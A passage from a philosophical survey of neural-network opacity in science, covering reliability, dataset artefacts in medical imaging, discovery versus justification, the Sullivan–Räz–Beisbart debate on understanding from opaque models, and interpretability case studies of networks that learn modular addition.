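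Rare but serious errors are another difficulty. Humphreys argues that if a face-recognition program with an excellent record identifies the wrong person as a murderer, that one error may be enough reason to stop calling the program reliable, even though it barely changes the success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that such errors occur when one of the signs of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. An example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software came from the Ariane 4, where it had worked well, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the code allowed. Formal verification would have revealed the fault, so the engineers lacked structural transparency, and the software's good record on the Ariane 4 could not make up for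 that.

### Finding artefacts

Creel uses "artefact" to mean behaviour that a system's designers neither expected nor wanted. A test score will not reveal an artefact if the test data share the peculiarity of the training data, as is often the case with medical images.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, studied about 158,000 X-rays from three American institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on X-rays from both places reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. The researchers also calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without considering the patients' lungs,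 would give an AUC of 0.861.

A second network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays. Heat maps showed that it relied partly on the corners of the images, where technicians place a small metal marker. The images therefore contained information about the hospital that the pneumonia network could have used, though this doesn't prove that it used the same marker. The most revealing figure, 0.861, came from knowing where each image was taken and how common pneumonia was there, which is a form of run transparency. The heat maps added some functional transparency by showing which parts of the image identified the hospital.

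Winkler and colleagues reported a neater experiment in *JAMA Dermatology* in 2019, using a commercial network for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with purple ink before removing it. The researchers showed the network 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink. The network correctly cleared 84% of the harmless moles without ink, but only 46% of the same moles with it. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, the figure rose to 97%. They found the ink's effect without looking at the network's weights, but they had to suspect the ink first. The likely explanation again lies in the training run, since melanomas in the training pictures probably had ink beside them more often than harmless moles did.

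Knowing one's own data may no longer be enough, because many researchers now start from a large network that someone else trained. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) built a COVID-19 detector on such a network. Its overall accuracy looked respectable, but it raised many false alarms on X-rays from one of its two sources. They traced these to writing on the images, which the borrowed network already treated as important. Anyone who builds on that network may inherit the same weakness, even if their own data contain no such images.

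### Discovery

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with hypotheses, and the context of justification, in which they show that the hypotheses are true. Opacity is a problem when a network's output is itself the finding, but it matters much less when the output only suggests where to look and scientists justify the result in another way.

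The clearest example is about knots, which to a mathematician are closed loops in space. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected a connection between a knot's signature, a whole number that comes from algebra, and several measurements of the geometry of the space around the knot. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, when chance would have given 25%, so there was probably something to find. The researchers then calculated how strongly the predictions depended on each measurement, and three stood out. The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found counterexamples to the first guess, refined it, and proved that every hyperbolic knot K satisfies

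|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³.

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, inj measures how narrow that space gets, and c is a fixed number. So the signature is roughly half the slope, and the right-hand side limits the error. The network doesn't appear in the proof, which would be just as valid if the idea had come from somewhere else.

Duede considers the objection that the researchers made the network partly transparent when they asked which measurements mattered, and replies that they could have found the same three by trying different combinations of inputs. But that would also have revealed what the network's predictions depend on. The example shows that the proof doesn't need transparency, though transparency may still help researchers find something to prove.

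In Duede's other example, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. It reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best available theory. Without looking inside the network, the researchers compared its maps of likely aftershocks with maps of known physical quantities, and found three quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. One was the von Mises yield criterion, which engineers use to predict when a material under stress will deform permanently. Geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant to aftershocks.

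Mignan and Broccardo (2019) later matched the network's score with a formula with only two adjustable numbers, so a deep network may not have been necessary. This doesn't undermine the hypothesis, which depends on how well the physical quantities predict real aftershocks.

Medicine has an established way to separate discovery from justification. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used BenevolentAI's software to search for existing drugs that might help, and found baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Durán asks what justified the researchers in believing this output. For patients, the more important evidence came from randomised trials, including the British RECOVERY trial, in which 12% of patients given baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those given only usual care. Those results would support the drug regardless of how researchers had found it.

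Scientists can use the same network's outputs as suggestions to test or as findings. Duede gives protein structure prediction as a case where the outputs are findings that need justification, while Scorzato lists it among the cases where researchers check the outputs independently. Both can be right, because biologists can use a prediction in either way. One who then determines the structure in a laboratory is using the prediction as a suggestion, while one who designs a drug around it without checking is treating it as a fact.

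### Understanding the phenomenon

Explaining a network is seldom anyone's final goal. Boge makes this point by borrowing the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. Mayr's example was a warbler that flew south on 25 August. The proximate cause was a mass of cold air, and an ultimate cause was the lack of food in winter. For Boge, the proximate aim of an interpretability method is likewise to explain some aspect of a model to somebody. The ultimate aim is whatever that person wants the explanation for, which depends on the setting.

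In medicine, the ultimate aim may be to save lives by getting patients to accept the safest treatment. A conference once asked its audience to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% death rate and a robot with a 2% death rate, but nobody could ask how the robot worked. All but one chose the human. An explanation might have changed their minds. In law, the ultimate aim may be to hold someone responsible. If a hiring program ranks a Black woman last because of her race, a manager who has seen an explanation of the ranking can't claim not to have known. Some aims don't require the explanation to be true. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, notes that an online shop may explain its recommendations only to make customers trust it or buy more. The shop can measure whether this works without telling customers anything accurate about the algorithm.

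Boge argues that the ultimate aim of science is to understand the subject matter. The philosopher Alexander Bird says that science aims at knowledge, and Boge replies that we may value knowledge because it helps us to understand. Boge also classes predicting and cleaning data as proximate aims. This makes the claim rather hard to refute, because Boge can treat any other aim as a step towards understanding. But for this section, it is enough that scientists often want to understand their subject and that an explanation of a network doesn't automatically help them to do so.

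Boge describes three paths from a network to the phenomenon it models. On the first, scientists find out how the network makes its predictions and learn a new way of approaching the subject themselves. They might discover, for instance, that it relies on a feature nobody had thought relevant. This path needs functional transparency, and scientists need more than a vague idea of the algorithm, because they hope to learn the method itself.

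On the second path, researchers build a different model that makes the same predictions and also explains them. Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021) compared a network's decisions about particle collisions with quantities that physicists already understood, to find a set that would lead to the same decisions. Wetzel (2025) searched for a readable formula that captures what a network has learned. Boge warns that researchers have mostly tried these methods on data they already understood well, and that new data may be much harder. Interpretability methods can help by showing which variables matter, but the earthquake researchers followed much the same path using only their network's outputs.

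On the third path, scientists study the network's predictions directly without explaining the network, so they need neither functional nor structural transparency. Boge expects this path to yield a weaker, objectual understanding. The philosopher Emily Sullivan is more hopeful about opaque models. In her view, the usual limit on understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and much of that evidence has to come from outside the model.

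### When mistakes are costly

Two researchers with the same aim may need different amounts of transparency if a mistake by one would do more harm. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk. Many hold that scientists should demand more evidence when an error would do more harm. Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* applies this to when we should accept that a network explains something.

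Sullivan compares two networks that researchers trained in much the same way. Esteva and colleagues (2017) taught one to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Wang and Kosinski (2018) taught the other to guess from photographs of faces whether people were gay, hoping to support a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Doctors already had good evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer. The link between faces and sexual orientation was controversial among scientists, and earlier attempts to read character from faces had served to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan concludes that the face network needed much stronger outside evidence before anyone accepted it as an explanation.

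The face study also needed more transparency, mainly of the functional kind, because researchers had to be surer which features the network used and that these were not artefacts. Saliency maps showed that the network relied heavily on make-up, hairstyle and other grooming, so its success was poor evidence about the shape of faces, let alone about hormones. If a more reliable interpretability method takes far more computing power, researchers should therefore use it when studying faces, but don't need to when studying handwritten numbers.

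The danger of a mistake seems to affect what people should do, not what they understand. The face network would have been poor evidence for the hormone theory even if nobody could have suffered from the error. But scientists never have complete evidence, so they have to decide when to stop checking and accept a result. Sullivan's argument is most convincing as an account of that decision.

It also applies only to using a network to explain and understand. The patients in the surgery example have a lot at stake, which gives them a reason to choose the opaque robot, as long as the figures are sound. Sullivan allows that high stakes may sometimes reduce the need for transparency when people only want to use a model.

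The table lists what each aim requires when mistakes are cheap.

| Aim | Functional transparency | Structural transparency | Run transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting, when people can check the results | Not needed | Useful for finding faults in the code | Needed to know which conditions the tests covered |
| Predicting, when nobody can check the results | Helps to judge where the network will fail | Needed to rule out hidden faults in the code | Needed to know which conditions the tests covered |
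| Finding artefacts | Shows which features the outputs depend on | Reveals faults in the code | Shows which peculiarities came from the data |
| Suggesting a hypothesis | Helpful but optional | Not needed | Helpful for avoiding false leads |
| Understanding by learning the network's method | Needed | Helps to confirm the method | Needed to rule out artefacts |
| Understanding by matching its predictions with an explanatory model | Helps to find the relevant variables | Not needed | Needed to rule out artefacts |
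| Understanding by using its outputs directly | Not needed | Not needed | Needed to rule out artefacts |

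## Must scientists understand a network to learn from it why something happens?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that scientists don't have to understand a model before it can help them understand something else. She claims that "model simplicity and transparency are not needed for understanding phenomena", even when the model is a neural network whose builders can't say how it works. The philosophers Räz and Beisbart are among her main critics, and the dispute has lasted partly because the two sides often mean different things by "understanding".

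### Sullivan's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Scientists who know which function a program computes do not also need to know how it computes it.
2. Scientists know roughly what their networks compute, even if they can't follow the details.
3. Networks that are equally opaque can teach us very different amounts about their phenomena.
4. So when a network fails to provide understanding, the main reason is a lack of evidence connecting it to the phenomenon, not its opacity.

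The claim about functions relies on examples such as factorials. The factorial of 7 is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040. One program finds it by keeping a running product as it counts. Another waits to multiply by 7 until it has found the factorial of 6, which requires the factorial of 5, and so on. These programs take different steps and use memory differently, but a scientist whose climate model needs a factorial can ignore the difference. Sullivan calls this kind of ignorance an implementation black box.

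Her other example is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and this continues until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind. The model shows how mild preferences could segregate a city without any racist institutions. Nobody needs to know which programming language the model runs in, or where the 267th coin went, to learn this from it.

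Sullivan grants that Schelling's model could hardly explain anything if we knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out. Likewise, someone who has never heard of factorials learns very little from a box that turns 7 into 5,040. So her argument depends on whether networks are black boxes at this highest level too, and she thinks they aren't. Researchers choose a network's task, data and training procedure, and they test it on new cases. They can also use saliency maps to check roughly which features it relies on. Joel Dudley, who worked on Deep Patient, the network that predicts disease from hospital records, once said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan thinks he lacked low-level detail, which matters about as little as the path of the 267th coin on Schelling's board.

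On this view, link uncertainty does matter. It is a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to its phenomenon, and Schelling's model had a lot of it at first. Anyone could see why the coins separated, but nobody had shown that real people's preferences about their neighbours helped to segregate real cities. The model therefore gave only a how-possibly explanation, an account of what might cause segregation, rather than a how-actually explanation, an account of what does. In the early 1990s, studies by the geographer William Clark provided some limited evidence that preferences were among the causes. The model had not changed, but people could now use it to understand some real segregation.

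Sullivan then compares Deep Patient with the networks that judge moles and faces, which are about equally opaque. Because the evidence linking the model to what it models was good for moles and poor for faces, the melanoma network can help doctors explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy, but the face network doesn't help anyone understand the origins of sexual orientation. Deep Patient is somewhere in between. Its builders tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 diseases, and it was unexpectedly poor at predicting diabetes without complications. They suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test did little to show which patients would develop it. If so, the network was partly predicting disease from doctors' decisions to order tests, which don't cause the disease.

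The comparison shows that evidence for the link makes a difference, but it doesn't show that opacity makes no difference, because opacity was the same in all three cases. Three cars with equally flat tyres will travel different distances on different amounts of petrol, even if the tyres are holding all of them back. The diabetes example even counts slightly against Sullivan, since researchers who want to know whether Deep Patient relies on doctors' decisions have to find out something about the model itself.

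### Digits are not factorials

In a direct reply to Sullivan, Räz and Beisbart (2022) deny that scientists know which function a network computes. Their example is a standard exercise in machine learning, in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 labelled images and researchers test it on another 10,000. Each image is 28 pixels wide and 28 pixels high. If every pixel is either black or white, the number of possible images is

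2^(28 × 28) ≈ 10^236.

The "true" classifier is the function that gives the right answer for every image of a digit. A short rule gives the factorial of any number, but nobody has a short rule for recognizing digits, and people have labelled only a tiny share of the images. The network computes its own function, which is usually close to the true one. That function is whatever the network's weights do to an image, and nobody can describe it briefly either.

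The problem is less serious than the huge number of images suggests, because nearly all of them are meaningless specks. People can also recognise digits they have never seen before, so they can check any answer by looking. Sullivan could say that nobody needs to know more about the function than this, but that reply works only where people can already tell the right answer. Nobody can look at a hospital record and see that the patient will develop schizophrenia. Deep Patient's builders knew they wanted it to predict disease, but they didn't know which outputs would do that.

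Räz and Beisbart also think that Schelling's model is a poor comparison, because Schelling chose the rule that moves the coins. The rule came with a simple story that anyone can reason with, about people leaving areas where they are heavily outnumbered. If training had produced the rule and nobody had worked out what it was, the segregated board would not have suggested preferences as a cause.

Saliency maps don't fill this gap, because each map covers a single image, and it could take an enormous number of them to show how a network works in general. Some methods may not even explain the one image. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether scrambling a network's weights would change the maps, and some widely used methods failed their tests. A map that looks the same afterward can't depend much on what the network has learned.

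### Succeeding for the wrong reasons

Räz and Beisbart's most ambitious argument starts from a puzzle about why networks work at all. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on standard sets of training images, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "lorry". The networks still learned the labels, which they must have memorised because there was no pattern to find, and they did badly on new images. Similar networks trained on the correct labels do well on new images, even though they evidently could memorise those labels too. Existing theory could not account for the difference, and by 2021 researchers had explained it mostly for simplified models.

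If nobody knows why a network succeeds, it may be succeeding for reasons unrelated to the causes of the phenomenon. Räz and Beisbart suggest that it would help to prove limits on how badly a network can perform, because a network that relied on an accident of its data would probably exceed them. This seems too hopeful, because such proofs have to assume something about the data, and a feature can reliably indicate a disease throughout the data without causing it. A doctor who wants to know why patients fall ill needs to know what the particular network relies on, rather than why networks in general do well. Räz and Beisbart accept that people could find out what a network relies on without a general theory.

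One example shows how hard it is to separate a model from its link to the phenomenon. Researchers trained a network to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of dying. It was very accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as low risk. Sullivan explains in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* that these patients did well because of how hospitals already treated them. A doctor who used the network to decide whom to treat might therefore have sent home people who needed care.

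Sullivan argues that the data did not represent what the doctors wanted to know. Räz and Beisbart use a similar case to show the danger of not knowing which features a model uses. Both descriptions are right. Finding the problem required knowing how the network rated patients with asthma and how hospitals treat them, and only the first is a fact about the network. Räz and Beisbart conclude that understanding a network and reducing link uncertainty usually go together, so Sullivan can't treat one as essential and the other as optional.

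Räz and Beisbart also question how much understanding Sullivan's examples provide. Sullivan says Deep Patient explains how it is possible to predict many diseases from hospital records. They reply that this is a fact about prediction and doesn't describe even a possible cause of schizophrenia. They accept that networks can make accurate predictions, show which things occur together and give researchers ideas. This can provide some objectual understanding, so they think Sullivan's thesis is plausible for this kind of understanding, though not very interesting. They reject it for explanatory understanding, which requires something close to a how-actually explanation.

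### A means or a target?

The philosophers Shech and Tamir (2023) argue in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context* that studying a network's hidden layers, those between its input and output, can improve our understanding of the phenomenon. They agree with Sullivan that some details of a model are irrelevant, like whether a map is in red or blue ink, but argue that others matter, like the connections the map shows. Sullivan replies that a program for drawing a subway map must get the connections between stations right, but how it works them out doesn't matter.

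Shech and Tamir also disagree with Sullivan about what a network helps us understand. Shech and Tamir propose that it helps us understand relationships between features in the data. Deep Patient would then help us understand how entries in hospital records go together, and it would be a mistake to expect it to explain why. Sullivan thinks this treats the model as the thing we want to understand, when it is only a means of understanding something else. Doctors study patterns in records because they want to understand diseases. They can use the network to identify possible causes, but further research has to show which are real.

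This reply uses a distinction from Lawler and Sullivan's *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*. In a model explanation, the core of the model is also the core of the explanation. An explanation is model-induced if building or using a model was a decisive part of finding it, even if the explanation never mentions the model. In one of their examples, honeybees tend to leave a food source before filling the stomach in which they carry nectar. Biologists studied this with a model in which the bee population is arbitrarily large, generations never overlap and only natural selection affects how behaviour evolves. None of this is true of real bees, but the model led to the explanation that bees maximise their energy efficiency instead of their rate of energy intake. That explanation doesn't mention arbitrarily large populations.

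Networks can induce explanations in this sense. The network that predicted aftershocks, for example, led researchers to physical quantities that geophysicists had overlooked, and a theory using those quantities wouldn't need to mention the network. But the honeybee model is transparent, and biologists could learn from it because they knew which quantity its imaginary bees maximised. An opaque network might have predicted just as well when a bee would leave a flower, without giving anyone the idea of energy efficiency.

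Sullivan has since conceded part of this. In her reply to Shech and Tamir, she says that scientists must know an algorithm's general goal, and that what else they need to know depends on the case. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares networks with simple, unrealistic models like Schelling's, which can be useful if scientists know how to translate facts about the model into claims about the world. A photograph of Barack Obama with inverted colours, for example, is as informative as an ordinary one to somebody who knows about the inversion. With a network, scientists first need an interpretability method to find out which features it used, and then a way to connect those features to the phenomenon. If nobody knows how to do this, Sullivan allows that opacity may start to matter. This position is much closer to her critics' view than her original claim that transparency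 is not needed.

### Beisbart's five conditions

Beisbart has since taken a more systematic approach. Suppose that a meteorologist trains a weather network, tests it and doesn't study it any further. It forecasts a thunderstorm, and the storm arrives. Does the meteorologist understand why? Beisbart draws on several theories of understanding to set out what this would take:

1. There is an explanation. This is an argument that leads to the storm and includes something explanatory, such as a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism, but nothing irrelevant.
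2. The explanation is correct, or at least fits the data in the most important respects.
3. The meteorologist accepts it.
4. The meteorologist can use it, for instance to work out what would have happened in slightly different conditions.
5. The meteorologist has good reason to accept it.

If the network supplies an explanation, it must lie in the way the network gets from its input to its output. Beisbart writes this out as an argument, which for a six-hour forecast would be:

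- At noon, the input quantities have the values x.
- The weather six hours later depends on those quantities in the way that the network's function f specifies.
- So at six o'clock, the output quantities have the values f(x).

If the values f(x) form the pattern of a thunderstorm, the argument's conclusion is that a storm will occur. This follows from the premises, and the network's good record is a reason to believe the premise about f. But an argument can show that something will happen without explaining why. A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but it doesn't explain the storm.

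The premise about f is the difficulty, because it states only that the weather behaves as the network computes, without giving a known law, a cause or a mechanism. In a physics-based simulation, the equations of fluid motion would replace this premise, and they also explain how many other fluids behave. Such simulations are opaque in Humphreys's sense too, so Beisbart thinks that this kind of opacity isn't the problem. The network's function may also break down into laws and causes, in which case Beisbart would say that the network contains an explanation, but the meteorologist doesn't know whether it does.

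The other conditions then fail too, or nobody can tell whether they hold. People can't accept, justify or use an explanation that they don't have, and they can't check whether it is correct. Beisbart therefore looks for weaker senses in which the conditions might hold. The meteorologist could believe that the network contains a correct explanation, much as someone can trust that Berta knows where the party is without knowing themselves. There could even be evidence for this. If the network forecasts well and uses air pressure, which meteorologists know affects later weather, it may well use air pressure in roughly the right way. But the network may contain only a possible explanation, not the actual one. The meteorologist also has to know beforehand that air pressure matters. Beisbart calls this reliance on prior knowledge "explanation in, explanation out", and says the same of a network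 that recovered Newton's law of gravitation after its builders had given it other parts of Newton's mechanics.

The meteorologist might also rerun the network with warmer air to see what changes. Beisbart thinks neither this nor a practised feel for the network's forecasts is enough for understanding, because the meteorologist's conclusions about altered cases would not come from an explanation. Rerunning the network also shows only what the meteorologist and the network can do together, not what the meteorologist understands.

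### Is the test too strict?

Perhaps networks provide a new kind of explanation that these conditions overlook. Epstein and Axtell, who simulate artificial societies, wrote in 1996 that people might one day take "Can you explain it?" to mean "Can you grow it?" Beisbart replies that, by this standard, anything that reproduced a phenomenon would explain it. A bell curve can closely match the distribution of people's heights, but it doesn't explain why people are as tall as they are.

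A more serious objection is that Beisbart's meteorologist does so little with the network. Someone who ran a physics-based simulation without knowing what was in it couldn't explain the storm either. Beisbart answers that writing the simulation required some knowledge of physics, whereas training a network doesn't. This is a real difference, but the example still leaves out most of what scientists do with networks.

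Beisbart accepts that scientists can learn more by running a model many times, and discusses an example from the philosophers Knüsel and Baumberger. Their model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, trained on data about the Earth's temperature and the influences that warm or cool the planet. It reproduced the observed warming only when the human influence was included, which suggests that human activity is at least part of the cause. Scientists could draw this conclusion without knowing how the random forest worked inside, but they had to know that it had captured the right correlations and that no other cause was changing along with the human influence. They needed climate science to know this, and also to explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet.

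Beisbart agrees with Sullivan that scientists can identify a cause without knowing a model's inner workings, but they differ over whether a strong link between the model and the phenomenon is enough for understanding. Beisbart points out that researchers could have excellent evidence that a network tracks correlations in the world and still have no explanation. Ray Fair's election formula has the same problem, even though anyone can read it.

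Sullivan could answer that she meant evidence about causes, because she describes the link as connecting the causes or dependencies in a model with those in the world. But researchers can't look for evidence about the causes a network points to until they know what those causes are, which requires learning something about the network. They may not have to learn much, since in the climate example it was enough to remove one influence and see what happened.

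### Replies from 2026

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even complete knowledge of a network would not be enough to explain the phenomenon it models. They imagine a perfectly reliable network and a perfectly faithful explanation of how it works. Researchers test reliability by comparing the network's outputs with what happens in the world, and they test faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the network. Neither test compares how the network works with how the phenomenon works.

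Oh and Jin begin with a study by DeGrave and colleagues (2021), who trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. When the researchers swapped these markers between images, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The networks lost about half their performance on X-rays from new hospitals, which exposed the problem.

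Suppose that, at every hospital anyone could test, sick patients lay on the table in a different position from healthy ones. A network could then pass every test by relying on posture. To detect this, researchers would have to alter the images or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. They would think of doing so only if they already knew that posture and disease are different.

Oh and Jin also consider a network whose outputs match the phenomenon on every possible input. Even this network might produce its outputs differently from how nature does, just as two networks can compute the same answers about a pair of switches in different ways. A scientist who assumed that nature works the way the network does could be right only by luck. Researchers could rule out some of the alternatives by building a known causal structure into the network, but Oh and Jin reply that the researchers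 would not have learned that structure from the network, since they put it there.

This argument seems right about mechanisms, but less clearly right about causes. If a network could correctly predict what would happen whenever somebody changed one of its inputs in the real world, scientists could learn a lot from it about what causes what, however it worked inside. Matching past records isn't enough for that, since the records may not show what happens when somebody deliberately changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. The argument counts against the hope that better interpretability methods will explain nature by themselves. It is a weaker objection to Sullivan, who has said from the start that the evidence has to come from outside the model.

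Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, are closer to Sullivan. The Event Horizon Telescope combines signals from radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. The analysis is slow, and an image from 2018 observations appeared only in 2024. Neural networks could speed this up. Doboszewski and Elder argue that if other methods provide independent checks, astronomers can rely on opaque networks and have little need to make them interpretable. Their argument is about whether astronomers can trust a result, which is easier to establish than why the gas around a black hole behaves as it does.

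Doboszewski and Elder are more worried about the simulations that astronomers use to interpret Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. These use familiar physics to model hot, electrically charged gas in very strong gravity, but Doboszewski and Elder consider them opaque because modellers don't fully understand why they succeed or fail. They think this limited understanding restricts how astronomers can use networks that depend on the simulations. Beisbart is right that it helps to know which laws a model contains, but this case suggests that knowing them may not be enough.

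### An explanation for one patient

Much of the dispute disappears once people specify what they want from a network. Scientists can often use one to get ideas for research, a sense of which things occur together, or evidence that one factor is a cause, without knowing how it works inside. Sullivan and Beisbart both accept this. But for a network to explain something as a theory does, scientists must know what explanation it contains and have evidence that the explanation is right.

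The two philosophers still disagree about cases in between. Sullivan thinks that once clinical trials and other studies had established the link between Deep Patient and disease, doctors could use the network to explain to patients why they were at risk. Suppose those studies confirmed a dozen causes of diabetes, and the network then put a patient at high risk. The patient would want to know which of the dozen applied to them, and a doctor who knew only the causes and the prediction could not say. Beisbart argues that researchers would at least have to find out which parts of the patient's record decided the prediction, and that they would need an interpretability method to do so. They would not have to follow the calculation weight by weight.

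## Must one understand the phenomenon to understand the network?

Sullivan and her critics disagree about whether scientists must understand a network to learn about the world from it. Scientists may also need to know something about the weather, for example, before they can understand a network that models it. How much they would need to know depends on what they want to find out about the network.

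### What a stranger to the subject can find out

Suppose an engineer receives the file of a trained network with every label removed. The inputs and outputs are numbered lists that could describe storms, proteins or court cases. The engineer can still learn a lot about the network, because the file contains all its weights and its architecture (the number of layers and how they connect). They can run the network on any input, record every neuron's activity, and calculate how strongly each neuron affects each output. They can also ablate a neuron, setting its activity to zero, and see which outputs change. With enough patience, they could find groups of neurons that work together and remove the parts that make no difference.

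Building a network may not take much knowledge of its subject either. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue that training amounts to fitting a curve to data, which people can do without the theories of the field the data come from. They accept that scientists need those theories to use the finished model. Knowing the subject can still help people build a network, as it did when Weyn and colleagues chose the weather quantities for theirs.

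The unlabelled file is not enough when the engineer wants to say what a part of the network represents. They might find a neuron that becomes active when input 7,001 is much lower than input 7,002, and whose activation raises output 40,312. To call it a detector of cold fronts, they would have to know what a cold front is and that the inputs are air temperatures at neighbouring places. Interpretability methods don't remove this need, because a researcher has to choose a concept before training a probe and name the features after training a sparse autoencoder.

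On some philosophical accounts, a model represents something only if scientists have interpreted it that way, as Schelling did when he let coins stand for people. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that ordinary work with networks lacks this step. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that many interpretability methods assume networks represent more than anyone has established. A name like "cold-front neuron" is therefore a hypothesis that the engineer would have to test.

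### Addition on a clock

Arithmetic is a good subject for studying this question because people understand it completely. Modular addition starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to add numbers modulo 113. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to show that 8 comes after 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, which showed that it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed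 generalisation "grokking".

To find out what had changed, they plotted the network's internal activity with the numbers in order, and saw waves. They then used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The network's first step made much use of only six frequencies, and only five of those mattered later.

Waves like these come from going round a circle, and a 12-hour clock shows how a circle can do addition. The numbers are 30 degrees apart, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. These add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn of 360 plus 90 more, and 90 degrees is the position of 3. The network works with the coordinates of each point, its cosine and sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

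cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The coordinates of 7 are about (−0.87, −0.5) and those of 8 are about (−0.5, −0.87). The identities turn these into (0, 1), the point at 90 degrees.

The network then gives every possible answer a score, cos(x + y − z), where z is the answer's angle. The score is highest, at 1, when z matches x + y. On the clock, 3 scores 1 and its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The network widens the gap by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart, and adding up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number after it would score about −2.

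A sum of five such waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The network did much worse when the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, and slightly better when they removed every frequency except those five. This is far stronger evidence than a saliency map provides, because the explanation covers every possible input and correctly predicts the effects of removing frequencies.

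The researchers could recognise the algorithm only because they knew the mathematics. If they had put the 113 symbols in a random order, their plots would have shown no waves, and someone who had never learned trigonometry would have seen only products of unexplained numbers. With enough patience, someone without this knowledge might still have noticed that the symbols lie on circles, or worked out from the table of answers that they behave like the hours on a clock, but they would have discovered modular arithmetic in doing so. People can learn the subject while studying the network, but they must understand it before they can say what the network is doing.

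Once researchers knew what to look for, they found the same identities in a network that generates images, as *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports.

### Clocks and pizzas

Knowing the subject isn't enough, however, because there may be several ways to do the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that many did not seem to add angles. They used the name "clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found and "pizza" for the new one.

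The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint is in the direction of 225 degrees. 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on this line through the centre. So unless the midpoint is the centre, which is on every such line, the network only has to compute which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it.

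The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When the researchers restricted one pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when it used three.

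This weakness also gives the pizza away. For two numbers a and b, the algorithms score a possible answer c as follows, where w converts numbers into angles:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. For single circles of that network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%.

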